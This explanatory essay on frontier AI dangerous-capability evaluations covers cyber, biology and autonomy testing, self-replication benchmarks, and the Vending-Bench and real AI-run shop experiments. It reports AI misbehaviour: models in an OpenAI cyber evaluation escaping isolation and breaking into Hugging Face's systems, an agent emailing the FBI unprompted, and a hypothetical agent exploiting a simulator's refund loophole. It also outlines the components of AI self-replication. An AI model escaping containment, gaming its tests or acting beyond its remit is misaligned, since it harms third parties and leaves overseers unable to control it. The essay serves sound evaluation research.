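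The argument still has weaknesses. Past incidents show which skills attackers needed then, but a model could find an attack that needs different ones. The margins can also be small. On CVE-Bench, which OpenAI uses to measure consistency, GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%, a difference of about three attempts out of 102 (34 challenges, run three times each). OpenAI's leadership also considered other evidence, which is sensible when the scores are so close.

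Anthropic ran out of necessary proxies for AI research in the same month. Its threshold at the time was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic used "rule-out" tasks as early proxies because it could easily rule this ability out if a model scored low enough on them, but Claude Opus 4.6 roughly reached the cutoff scores. On one task, the model scored more than twice as high with an experimental harness as with the standard one. Anthropic still concluded that the model was below the threshold, mainly because of staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees.

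METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) finds that survey inadequate. When employees were asked how likely the model was to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, the lowest answer they could choose was "<50%", which can't distinguish a negligible risk from a 40% one. Five employees gave a higher answer. Anthropic then contacted them, and one never directly answered the question. METR nonetheless agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own evaluations and because, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported the model automating a dangerous field of research. This is also an argument from failure, and its strength depends on how hard users tried to automate such research.

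According to *Section 2*, Anthropic has since put less emphasis on ruling capabilities in or out and more on assessing overall risk. It still claims that its models can't do certain things, but these claims now concern higher levels of capability. In September 2026, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

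### Precursors and the gap before danger

The argument from failure becomes more ambitious when developers use it to predict future models. If the current model lacks a precursor of the dangerous capability, they assume that they can safely continue training. Barnett and Thiergart list seven assumptions behind this. Three are similar to the assumptions for existing models: evaluators must anticipate the ways in which the next models could cause harm, choose valid proxies for the precursors, and elicit the precursors fully. The other four are that:

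- the precursor is necessary for the dangerous capability to develop;
- the gap between them, measured in computing power, is large enough for evaluators to notice the precursor and stop;
- evaluators are tracking everything that improves models, including better data and algorithms as well as computing power;
- evaluators can turn this information into accurate forecasts.

Even if a capability requires a precursor, testing for the precursor may give a warning too late. Barnett and Thiergart accept that a model will probably learn basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. But if both abilities improve sharply between one evaluation and the next, evaluators will detect them at the same time. Two capabilities can also appear at once because a third factor produces both. More frequent testing helps when the precursor appears shortly before the other capability,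 but not when they appear together.

Recent cyber results show how short the gap can be. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reports that scores on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system to find a hidden string, rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. By February 2026, OpenAI was treating a model as High. A developer that tested only every six months could have measured 27% in one test and been unable to rule out High in the next. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical for its next model, Astra. OpenAI had responded to the trend by planning as though each new model could reach High, so it did not have to guess the length of the gap.

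Models don't always gain capabilities in the same order, either. GPT-5.2-Codex failed two simulated network attacks in all 16 attempts, although the older GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had succeeded at both. Developers who treated success in those scenarios as a precursor to dangerous capabilities might wrongly conclude that the newer model was further from them in every respect.

METR thinks Anthropic's use of AI research as an early proxy for dangerous research in other fields is probably reasonable, but it wants an explicit argument, ideally with evidence about which fields AI automates first. It also points out that ruling out full automation, the capability Anthropic was testing for, isn't enough, because the danger might arrive earlier. AI progress could still accelerate dramatically if AI ran all the experiments while people only chose the direction.

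There is some evidence that precursors can help forecast capabilities. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports successful forecasts of when abilities would emerge in small models, including in three blind tests. One of these abilities depends on induction heads, components that help a model continue a pattern it has already seen, and researchers know what precedes them. According to the paper, however, most capabilities of concern have no known precursor.

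It also recommends training some models in which the capability can't develop, for example by removing the training signal it needs. If the supposed precursor still appears in these models, it is a false alarm. Such runs would let researchers measure something like the 40% in the numerical example. Leading developers usually have only one large training run, with no comparison run in which the capability was blocked.

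### A failure caused by memory and a success caused by a shortcut

Suppose a model loses money in the shop because it forgets which deliveries are on the way and orders everything twice. Its harness has poor memory tools, and the model would make a profit if it had a reliable ledger. Passing the proxy may still be necessary for having the broader capability, but the evaluators didn't get the model's best performance, so the result shows only that the model fails with this harness, not that it lacks the capability.

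OpenAI attributes GPT-5.2-Codex's record score on capture-the-flag challenges partly to compaction, a method that lets a model keep working coherently after it has filled the space for its input. A test without compaction would have underestimated what the model could do for users who had it. The shop's evaluators could likewise give the model a ledger and rerun the test. If the model still lost money, they would have better evidence that it can't manage resources. If it made a profit, they would have to decide whether keeping records is part of managing resources.

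Now suppose another model makes a large profit by learning to complain about every order, because the simulated wholesaler grants a refund for any complaint, even when the goods have arrived. The profit doesn't show that the model manages resources well, since it could exploit this mistake without that skill.

But a pass can still be informative when the solution is unexpected. GPT-5.2-Codex was the first OpenAI model to succeed at a simulated attack called Leaked Token, by a path that the designers hadn't intended. Its success is poor evidence that it has the particular skills the scenario was designed to test, but reasonable evidence that it can break into networks of that kind, because real attackers can also use unintended paths. How much such a pass shows depends on whether the path would exist outside the test. A real wholesaler would soon stop paying for false complaints, while a real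 network might well have the weakness that the model found.

The unintended solution should also reduce confidence in the argument from failure. If Leaked Token had a path its designers missed, real networks probably have paths evaluators have missed too, and a model might take one without a skill the evaluators considered necessary.

### Using two tasks together

The best way for evaluators to address these problems is to use two tasks, an easy one that almost every capable model would pass and a hard one that almost no incapable model would pass. Suppose the easy task is the one in the numerical example, which 95% of capable models and 40% of incapable models would pass, and the hard task is one that 30% of capable models and 1% of incapable models would pass. If the two results are independent among capable models and also among incapable models, the 10,000 models divide as follows.

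| Result | Capable models | Incapable models | Probability that the model is capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails the easy task | 50 | 5,400 | 0.9% |
| Passes the easy task, fails the hard one | 665 | 3,564 | 16% |
| Passes both | 285 | 36 | 89% |

Both tasks are needed because failing the hard one would, by itself, only lower the probability from 10% to about 7%, and passing the easy one would only raise it to 21%.

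The pair is less useful when a model gets the middle result, as 42% of these models would. Irregular, a security company, got a similarly mixed result when it tested GPT-5.2-Codex. The model succeeded about 80% of the time on challenges involving software flaws and network attacks, but solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, which require it to plan and carry out attacks in several stages. It is hard to conclude from these results either that the model lacks offensive cyber skills or that it could run a serious attack by itself.

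Evaluators should give a model the hard task even if it fails the easy one. If a model fails the easy task, which is supposedly necessary for the capability, but passes the hard one, which is nearly sufficient, it has probably found another path to the capability, had trouble with the harness, or used a shortcut on the hard task. Evaluators who stopped after the first failure would miss this.

The calculation also depends on the two tasks going wrong for different reasons. If both use the same poor memory tools, a capable model may fail both, and the second failure adds little evidence. If both run in a simulator with the same mistake, an incapable model may pass both, and the 89% will be far too high. Using different harnesses and having different people build the tasks would reduce this problem. For models with the middle result, developers still have to decide how much risk to accept.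 OpenAI made such a decision when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High without proof, which meant putting safeguards on a model that may not have needed them.

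## How evaluators choose a stand-in task

Testing a model on an easy task and a hard one helps only if both tasks have something to do with the capability in question. Evaluators have no single agreed method for finding such tasks, but their published plans have enough in common to set out as seven steps:

1. State the claim that the score should support, including who would use the model and for what.
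2. Describe the real activity and the different ways someone could reach the outcome.
3. Find the steps that limit success, where people without the model usually get stuck.
4. Pick or build tasks that test those steps.
5. Choose which parts of the real setting to simulate and which to drop.
6. Set a pass mark.
7. Record what the tasks leave out.

The third step is easy to skip because models can do many impressive things that were never the obstacle. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, gives the example of propaganda. A model can write it in bulk, but political influence also requires an audience that trusts the source, so a writing test would be poor evidence of a model's ability to gain influence.

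The limiting step also depends on who is trying. CSIS pictures each actor as starting with a partly built ladder. An amateur who wants a biological weapon lacks materials, a laboratory and practical skill, and a model's advice can't supply the first two. A well-equipped laboratory has all three and might only need help with one technical problem. An evaluator who claims that a model "can't help make a biological weapon" therefore has to specify whom it couldn't help.

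### From a risk to a pass mark

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues take most of these steps for cyberattacks. They set out the argument from failure as a developer might make it about hacking, without testing a model themselves. The overall claim is that releasing the developer's model creates no unacceptable cyber risk. They don't attach a number to "unacceptable" because they think nobody can yet evaluate a numerical risk limit reliably.

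Goemans and colleagues then divide attacks into conventional and novel ones. Evaluators can use experience with conventional attacks to list the main possibilities and build tests for them. For novel attacks, which tests can't cover, the developer monitors the model after release and promises to revise the argument or withdraw the model if one appears. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that harm could occur before the developer responds, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

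For conventional attacks, each *risk model* combines an attacker, a method and a target. The main example is a technical non-expert who uses the AI system to find and exploit software flaws in critical national infrastructure. The risk is unacceptable if the system lets this person perform as well as a cybersecurity apprentice, the next tier up. Developers should test at least the easiest risk models, since a system that can't help with these is unlikely to help with harder ones. This saves work, but the tasks that are difficult for AI systems may differ from those that are difficult for people.

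The example risk model involves finding flaws and exploiting them, and each capability has its own suite of capture-the-flag challenges. In the flaw-finding suite, a model might have to identify the file that contains a flaw and then the lines of code responsible. These challenges are convenient because a program can grade them. Developers still have to show that success on the challenges predicts success against real infrastructure, either by showing that the challenges resemble the steps of a real attack or by citing evidence from experiments or experts.

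Developers set the pass mark by having non-experts and apprentices attempt the same challenges with only an internet search, and they use the results to interpret the model's scores. If the model can't bring a non-expert up to the apprentices' score, the developer concludes that it provides no dangerous help. However, volunteers in a study may be less determined than criminals, which would make the apprentices' score too low. Developers should also test the model as an agent working on its own, because an attacker with some technical skill could build such an agent and get more out of it than by asking questions.

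Separate scores for the two suites may also miss how the steps interact. Suppose a model can find half of the flaws in a network and can exploit half of all the flaws. Multiplying the scores suggests that it could both find and exploit a quarter of them. But if it can exploit exactly the flaws it can find, the true figure is a half, and if it can exploit only the ones it misses, the figure is zero. The user's skill also matters, because someone who already knows how to exploit flaws needs the model only to find them.

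Evaluators can address this by including some tasks that run from start to finish. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built simulated networks for this purpose, including one in which a model must find nine flags that together make up an attack. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), models were increasingly able to get the easiest of the first three flags but rarely got the other two. These results still describe each flag separately, so they don't show how often a model could get all three in one attempt.

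In the last step, the template records what was left out as *defeaters*, which are reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence. For example, governments keep some attack methods secret, so evaluators may not know the easiest one. Attaching each defeater to a particular claim is more useful than giving a general list of limitations, because readers can see which part of the argument would fail.

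### Three designs for testing autonomy

The procedure is harder to follow when the target is as broad as autonomous operation, an AI system's ability to get things done in the world without human help. In 2024 and 2025, three organisations designed quite different tests for it.

METR's 2024 protocol used a range of computer tasks, grouped into seven levels by how long they take a person. Evaluators average a model's success rate within each level and add the averages to get a total, L. They then convert L into a time horizon of 4^L / 60 hours. The table shows two hypothetical models that METR used as illustrations.

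| Time a person needs | Example of a task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 minutes | Answer a very quick research question | 100% | 100% |
| 4–15 minutes | Fix a small bug | 94% | 70% |
| 15–60 minutes | Repair a Linux server | 80% | 60% |
| 1–4 hours | Make a phishing site with a login page | 50% | 50% |
| 4–16 hours | Replicate a machine-learning paper | 10% | 40% |
| 16–64 hours | Find duplicate payments across currencies and time zones | 0% | 30% |
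| 64–256 hours | Break into a network and turn it into a botnet | 0% | 20% |
| **Horizon** | | **1.7 hours** | **2.8 hours** |

Model A's rates add up to 3.34, which gives a horizon of 4^3.34 minutes, or about 1.7 hours. METR suggested, as a very conservative limit, that a model with a horizon below one hour was unlikely to pose a substantial risk of catastrophe. METR would distrust Model B's score, because a model that fails many short tasks but completes some month-long ones probably has a problem that doesn't show in the total.

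This design gives a smooth scale, which helps evaluators follow trends and leave a safety margin. But fixing a server has no special connection to causing a catastrophe. METR was betting that the first dangerous autonomous models would be good at computer work in general, and it said the protocol would miss a model that was extraordinarily persuasive but bad with computers.

Google DeepMind started from particular tasks that an AI system might need to do to spread and sustain itself. Phuong and colleagues divided each task into milestones that an agent must pass in order. They ran the agent ten times from the start of each milestone, with the earlier work already done for it. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses one of these tasks, which had four milestones. Two early Gemini models failed every unguided run at every milestone, and Phuong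 and colleagues put the chance of completing the whole task in one trial below 1 in 2,700. Multiplying the small probabilities of passing each milestone gives a much smaller one for the whole task, so forty short runs could support a limit that would otherwise take thousands of full runs.

That limit applies to a single trial, but an agent in the world could keep trying. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show that the risk then depends on how much progress the agent loses with each failure. Let p be the chance of passing any given milestone on one try, and B the total number of tries across all milestones. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, it needs four successes in a row, and its chance of finishing is about Bp⁴ when Bp⁴ is small. If it keeps its progress, it needs only four successes in total, and the chance is about (Bp)⁴/24 when Bp is small.

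With 97.5% confidence, the same forty failures imply that the chance of finishing stays below 1% for at least 169 attempts in the first case, but for only 10 in the second. The second case is often more realistic, since an agent that has opened a bank account doesn't lose it by failing to rent a server. Both calculations also assume that the agent can't skip a milestone and that it performs no better in the real world than from the prepared starting points. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite a finding by Højmark and colleagues that estimates from milestones can understate success on the whole task.

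AISI's RepliBench (2025) divides self-replication into four components: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, copying the model onto it, and maintaining access. Tasks include passing a bank's identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider. On 11 of the 20 tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. Models did best at getting money and computing power and struggled to copy themselves and maintain access. A system has to get through every stage, so the weakest stage matters more than the average of 60%. AISI also notes that the tasks are simplified and that a real system would have to complete the stages in sequence, undetected.

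RepliBench is the best of these designs for finding what limits models, and METR's is the best for tracking progress over time. Only the milestone method estimates the chance of completing a whole task, but that estimate is the most sensitive to assumptions about how an agent would behave outside the test.

All three organisations have since partly changed their approach. METR now reports the length of task that a model completes half the time. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) tracks stealth and situational awareness (a model's understanding of its own circumstances) and relies on "early warning evaluations" without prescribing milestones. AISI was still reporting RepliBench results in December 2025, but in 2026 it reported that the length of task that models can complete in its narrow cyber suite was doubling every few months, a measure closer to METR's.

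### A substitute for dangerous laboratory work

Evaluators worry that AI models could help novices acquire dangerous biology laboratory skills. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with five safer tasks that stand in for the dangerous work. They randomly gave 77 of 153 novices access to leading AI models and the internet; the other 76 had only the internet. The participants worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks in summer 2025, and the staff who assessed their results didn't know which participants had access to the models.

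The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four people with AI models did so (5.2%), compared with five who had only the internet (6.6%).

Written tests from the same period had suggested a much larger effect. According to AISI, models outperformed experts with PhDs on open-ended biology questions and on troubleshooting. Non-experts who used a model to write a laboratory plan had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one as people who used only the internet. If that effect had carried over fully to the trial, about 25% of the group with models would have completed the core tasks.

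Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. The trial is good evidence against an effect that large, but it can't rule out a smaller one. Because so few people finished, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. An analysis added after the trial estimated that models made success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

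The most likely explanation for the gap is that written tests measure knowledge, while novices also lacked hands-on skill and the ability to recognize a wrong answer. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone. Novices also don't know what to ask, whereas the tests use questions written by experts. A written test might be a better proxy for how much a model could help a trained biologist, but the trial can't settle this because it recruited only novices.

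More worryingly, AISI also reports, in general terms, that novices in its own studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such relationship on the one task where they checked. Even if the relationship exists, the model's help may not explain it, because persistent people may both ask more questions and do better work.

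The trial is itself a proxy, because participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of doing one project from start to finish. The models are also more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst that a leading model could enable.

### Realism and control

Many of the trial's departures from reality made the comparison clearer. For example, Hong and colleagues blocked email and messaging apps, which a real attacker could use to ask a friend for help. Without that rule, a participant's success might have been due to the friend and not the model. Realism also limited the data available for comparison. The tasks were hard and time was limited, so only nine people finished the core tasks. Counting intermediate steps provides more data, but a person who completes more steps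 may still never finish.

Realistic cybersecurity tests can be dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in a cyber evaluation had escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. CSIS concludes that safe tests can't reproduce real networks perfectly and, after such failures, shouldn't try to. Stricter isolation would remove things that real attackers use, so a model might score lower only because the test is more contained. Evaluators who tighten their controls should rerun older models in the new environment before comparing scores.

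### Who should set the pass mark?

To set a pass mark, evaluators must judge how much real help a given score represents, which is a question of fact, and how much risk is acceptable, which is a question of values. Human baselines can help with the first question but not the second. Goemans and colleagues leave the second to others because the answer also depends on the model's benefits. In its protocol, METR gave the example of a 1% chance that a laboratory causes a catastrophe over its lifetime. METR called this much higher than most industries tolerate and said that the global community should decide.

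Running more tests doesn't settle whether the threshold is in the right place, which is where METR expected most of the uncertainty to be. It expected much less uncertainty about which side of the threshold a model fell on.

Developers usually answer both questions themselves. Google DeepMind, for example, sets both its capability thresholds and the "alert thresholds" that provide its safety buffer. When a model triggers an alert, the company investigates, with outside experts as needed, and may change the threshold if it decides that the risk is acceptable and the dangerous capability is still far off.

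There are good reasons to let developers replace a test after a model crosses its threshold. The first threshold is partly a guess, and a test that every new model passes no longer gives a useful warning. But a company that wants to release a model has an interest in deciding that the result was a false alarm. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the framework, criticizes the framework's reliance on internal judgement with limited external accountability. METR warned in 2024 that developers who replace a test after a model crosses the threshold may face intense pressure to build one that gives the result they want.

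CSIS wants US government agencies and independent experts to develop the tests, and evaluators to repeat them after material changes in a model's performance. But outsiders know less about the models and may be too slow when scores change within months. As a sensible compromise, developers could propose the tasks and pass marks, and an outside body could approve them before anyone sees the results. Governments would decide how much risk is acceptable. The outside body would also have to approve later changes and examine the tasks as closely as the pass mark, because a developer that can't raise the mark could still keep its model below it by choosing tasks the model does badly.

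## A simulated shop as a test of managing resources

An outside body approving the shop game would need to know what its rules reward and whether its scores predict how a model would run a real shop. Vending-Bench suits this check because Andon Labs, which Backlund and Petersson founded, has also put models in charge of real vending machines, a shop and a café.

### How the game works

The agent uses its $500 to stock twelve slots, six for small items and six for large ones. When it emails a wholesaler, GPT-4o writes the reply using real information about the company from the internet. To buy anything, the agent must email a list of products and quantities, a delivery address and an account number to charge. The goods arrive a few days later, and the agent tells its helper to load them into the machine.

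GPT-4o also supplies the numbers behind customer demand. For each product, it generates a reference price, a usual number of daily sales and a *price elasticity*, which is how strongly sales respond to price. Once a day, the simulator works out how much of each product customers buy:

1. It compares the agent's price with the reference price and uses the elasticity to scale the usual sales up or down.
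2. It adjusts the result for the day of the week, the month and the weather.
3. It rewards a good variety of products, and cuts sales by up to half if there are too many.
4. It adds random noise, rounds the number and limits sales to what is in the machine.

Suppose a drink costs the agent $1 and usually sells ten a day at its reference price of $2, and each 1% increase over that price cuts sales by 1.5%. At $2, the daily profit is $10. At $2.20, average sales fall to 8.5 but the profit rises to $10.20. At $2.40, sales fall to 7 and the profit drops to $9.80. The agent sees only what customers bought, so it has to find a good price by trying several.

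Each action takes between five minutes and five hours of simulated time, and the agent can also skip to the next morning. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. Because the limit applies to messages, an agent that sends fewer messages a day gets more days to trade. Backlund and Petersson ranked the models by average net worth over their five runs.

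The game is meant to test both long-term coherence and the ability to acquire capital, but these require different designs. To test coherence, Backlund and Petersson kept every step simple, so a model that fails has probably lost track of what it was doing. A test of acquiring capital should include difficult decisions, such as whether to borrow or when to enter a new market, but the game has few of these.

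### The first results

The table shows some of the scores from February 2025. Developers have long since replaced these models.

| Player | Average net worth | Worst run | Average items sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,217.93 | $476.00 | 1,560 |
| o3-mini | $906.86 | $369.05 | 831 |
| Human (one session) | $844.05 | – | 344 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582.33 | $420.50 | 473 |
| GPT-4o | $335.46 | $265.65 | 258 |

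The human had no prior knowledge of the task and played for five hours, which covered 67 simulated days. One session isn't enough to measure how much human results vary. The player thought bankruptcy would be very unlikely no matter how many times they played, and Backlund and Petersson also expect people to be more consistent than models.

At its best, Sonnet kept track of its remaining stock and average daily sales, and identified that sales rose at weekends, a pattern the human never noticed. In its shortest run, it acted as if an order had arrived when it hadn't, so its helper had nothing to load. It eventually declared the business closed, and when the $2 fee kept leaving its account, it emailed the FBI to report a financial crime.

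Most of the failures began when the agent tried to restock on the morning of the delivery date given in a wholesaler's email, before the goods had arrived. A person would have checked again later, but the models tried to solve a problem that didn't exist and rarely recovered. In another run, o3-mini spent about 1,300 messages describing the tools it would use instead of using them.

These breakdowns mostly happened because the models misunderstood their situation. Poor commercial decisions were only occasionally the cause, as when GPT-4o mini sold more than the human but charged too little. A full memory doesn't explain the failures either. On average, Sonnet stopped selling 51 days after its memory had filled up, and GPT-4o mini did worse when Backlund and Petersson gave it a larger memory. The early scores therefore reflect coherence more than the ability to manage resources.

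A model that gave up almost immediately could score higher than one that traded badly for two months. Sonnet's worst run sold nothing and ended with $476, which is the original $500 minus twelve daily fees. GPT-4o kept selling for 65 days on average and finished with $335.

### When unsold stock counts as wealth

Net worth includes unsold stock at the wholesale price the agent paid. Suppose an agent spends $300 on 200 cans of drink. Its cash falls by $300 and the value of its stock rises by $300, so its score stays the same, even if it already had more cans than it could ever sell. The score also stays the same if the wholesaler charged twice the normal price. Both mistakes would hurt a real shop, which has to store its goods, throw away food that goes off and keep enough cash to pay its bills.

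In the highest-scoring run, Sonnet based its orders on what was in the machine and ignored what was in storage, so it bought more goods whenever the machine ran low instead of using the ones it had. Its storage filled up as the run went on, which Backlund and Petersson consider a degree of mismanagement. Only one of the ten runs by Sonnet and o3-mini finished with more than $500 in cash, and it wasn't the run with the highest net worth.

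Buying stock at cost can't raise net worth above the starting $500, so Sonnet's high score shows that it made money by selling goods for more than it paid. But the score barely reflects whether an agent orders sensible amounts, so it didn't show how badly Sonnet used that money. This is a case of missing content, because using money well is a large part of managing resources.

### The same job in a real office

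In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs ran Project Vend, an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a small, real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco lunchroom. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Employees could message the agent, nicknamed Claudius, on Slack. Anthropic considered an office shop a good preliminary test of whether AI can manage and acquire economic resources.

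Claudius lost money. It was good at finding suppliers of unusual products and refused requests for harmful items, but customers easily talked it into discounts, and it gave some goods away. It offered employees 25% off although they made up almost all of its customers. When someone pointed this out, it said it would end the discounts but brought them back within days. After one employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others wanted metal cubes too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. Buying them caused the steepest fall in its net worth. It also passed up easy profits, such as an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that sold online for $15.

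Most of these mistakes couldn't happen in the original Vending-Bench, because a formula simulates the customers and they can't ask for a discount, make an offer or complain. A model could therefore do well in the simulation and still have the weakness that did the most damage in the office.

The office shop is also an imperfect criterion. Andon Labs acted as the wholesaler, and the agent's email tool couldn't send real emails. The customers worked at an AI company and immediately tried to make the agent misbehave. Customers of an ordinary office shop would have less reason to do that, so Sonnet 3.7 might have lost less money elsewhere.

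Andon Labs saw similar problems elsewhere. By August 2025, it had installed seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies, using six models and serving more than 500 people. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports total sales of over $14,000 but says that no agent made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly intervened. One agent, running Claude Sonnet 4, offered $50 of store credit for $1. A customer ordered a thousand of these, and the agent let him pay the $1,000 bill with his new credit. Andon Labs acknowledges that the setting is less realistic because customers try to trick the agents several times a day, but it values the free safety testing.

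### Why the second phase is not a clean test

The office shop did much better in its second phase. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), published in December, reports that weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared. It would be convenient to conclude that newer models are better at running shops, but Anthropic changed many things at once:

- **Models:** Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5 replaced Sonnet 3.7.
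- **Tools:** Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, keep records on customers, use a web browser and collect payment before ordering.
- **Procedures:** It had to research the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product.
- **Colleagues:** One new agent acted as chief executive and another designed custom merchandise.
- **Customers:** Employees grew tired of pressing for deals, and the business expanded to New York and London.

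Anthropic also kept changing the set-up, so the two phases have no clear boundary. The company thinks the procedures were among the most useful changes. The chief executive was probably less helpful. Discounts fell by about 80% after Anthropic added it, but it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds.

Anthropic could have measured how much the new models contributed by running Sonnet 3.7 with the new tools and procedures, or Sonnet 4.5 with the old ones, for similar customers over the same weeks. Even without that comparison, the improvement is useful evidence about elicitation. If the tools and procedures were responsible for much of it, then the losses in phase one were partly due to a poor harness and didn't establish that Sonnet 3.7 couldn't run a shop.

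The customers also mattered. Anthropic lent the agent to reporters at the Wall Street Journal because its own staff had lost interest in tricking it. According to Futurism, the newsroom's agent began with $1,000, and its purchases, including a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, ruined it financially. The reporters tested the set-ups from both phases, so this isn't a controlled comparison either, but it is a good reason not to assume that an agent that makes a profit in one office would do so in another.

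### A harder simulation

Andon Labs used what it had learned from its real machines to build Vending-Bench 2, released in November 2025. Wholesalers may now try to cheat the agent, deliveries can be late or fail, and customers demand refunds. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, each run lasts a simulated year and the score is the average final money balance across five runs.

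Scoring by money balance removes the incentive to hoard, since unsold goods no longer add to the score. It creates a smaller problem at the end of the year, when the agent should stop restocking and sell its remaining stock. A real shopkeeper who expects to open the next day shouldn't do that. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote itself notes with names such as "endgame_plan", which suggests it was preparing for the end of the year.

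In mid-2026, Petersson reported that Claude Opus 4.7 was first, GLM-5.2 second and GPT-5.5 third. The slides from his talk, which AI Engineer (2026) reproduces, plot the balances on a scale that runs to $10,000. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could reach about $63,000 in a year, so even the leading model made only around a sixth of that at best. (Claude Opus 5 later averaged $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), but in a version where models compete with each other, so the scores aren't comparable.)

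Opus 4.8 did much worse on Vending-Bench 2 than the older Opus 4.7, which surprised Andon Labs. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) finds that the newer model sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, including over $9,000 for a "membership" in one run. It also accepted prices about twice as high and often left its machine mostly empty. These are poor decisions about money and stock, whereas many runs of the first version ended because of confusion over deliveries. Vending-Bench 2 therefore seems to cover more of what managing resources involves.

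Part of the gap came from the reasoning effort setting. Opus 4.8 did much better when Andon Labs reduced the setting from "Max" to "High", though it remained behind Opus 4.7, so the "Max" score alone understated the model's ability. At "Max", the model used about five times as many reasoning tokens and had to compress its history more than twice as often, and Andon Labs suspects that it forgot things as a result. Petersson's explanation is that Anthropic had removed a part of the model's training intended to develop business skills. Nobody has separated the two effects.

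### A real shop and a real café

By 2026, Andon Labs thought running a vending machine was too easy for the best models. In April, it opened a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, with an AI agent managing each and people doing the physical work.

The shop's agent, Luna, runs on Claude. Andon Labs gave it $100,000 and told it to build a profitable business. Luna chooses the products, sets the prices and arranges the shifts, although Moneywise notes that Andon Labs staff still approve significant purchases.

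Reports of the shop's finances conflict. In August, Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, citing the New York Times, reported that the shop had lost $62,000 after four months. A month later, *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), from the German retail news site etailment, reported that just over $60,000 of the budget was left and that revenue had been about $20,000. The money lost may have been confused with the money remaining in one of the reports.

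Neither figure is likely to be the full loss. By etailment's numbers, the shop had spent about $60,000, which is the $40,000 missing from its budget plus the $20,000 it had taken in. Five months of rent at $7,500 a month comes to $37,500, and the AI model had cost about $20,000 to run. That would leave only about $2,500 for stock and wages, which can't be enough. Andon Labs formally employs the staff (Fortune, 2026), so it may pay some of the bills from outside Luna's budget.

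Some of Luna's decisions were clearly bad for business. It charged $48 for a book that normally costs $25, and it approved every request for time off, even when this left the shop without staff and forced it to close. Its leniency with employees resembles the eagerness to please customers that cost Claudius so much money.

The café's agent, Mona, first ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and set up the business well. It obtained permits, advertised for staff and opened accounts with wholesalers. Then it bought far too much. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, lists 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs as saying that Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. After less than a month, the café had spent over $16,000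 of its $21,000 budget and sold $5,700 worth of food and drink, though some of the spending was on one-off set-up costs.

An Andon Labs employee thought that Mona forgot earlier orders once they no longer fitted in its memory. Whatever the cause, Sonnet also made the mistake of hoarding in its best run of the original game. Hoarding didn't reduce Sonnet's net worth, but Mona's hoarding used up much of the café's money.

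Andon Labs later replaced Gemini with GPT-5.5. By then, according to ynet's *הסיוט הגדול הגיע*, an Israeli report from August, Mona had spent about $38,000 and taken in $9,000. Petersson puts the loss at only 6,000, without naming the currency, but his figure excludes fixed costs. He thought GPT-5.5 was doing better, but warned the comparison was messy because Gemini had been in charge during the rush of publicity after the opening.

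GPT-5.5 was harder to manipulate than Gemini. Gemini had agreed to a 99% discount when a customer asked for one, while GPT-5.5 refused even a free item for someone who offered to promote the café to 17,000 followers. But GPT-5.5 also made new mistakes. When Andon Labs asked it to justify the opening hours, it said they were the best ones because it had no sales at other times, but it had no sales then because the café was closed.

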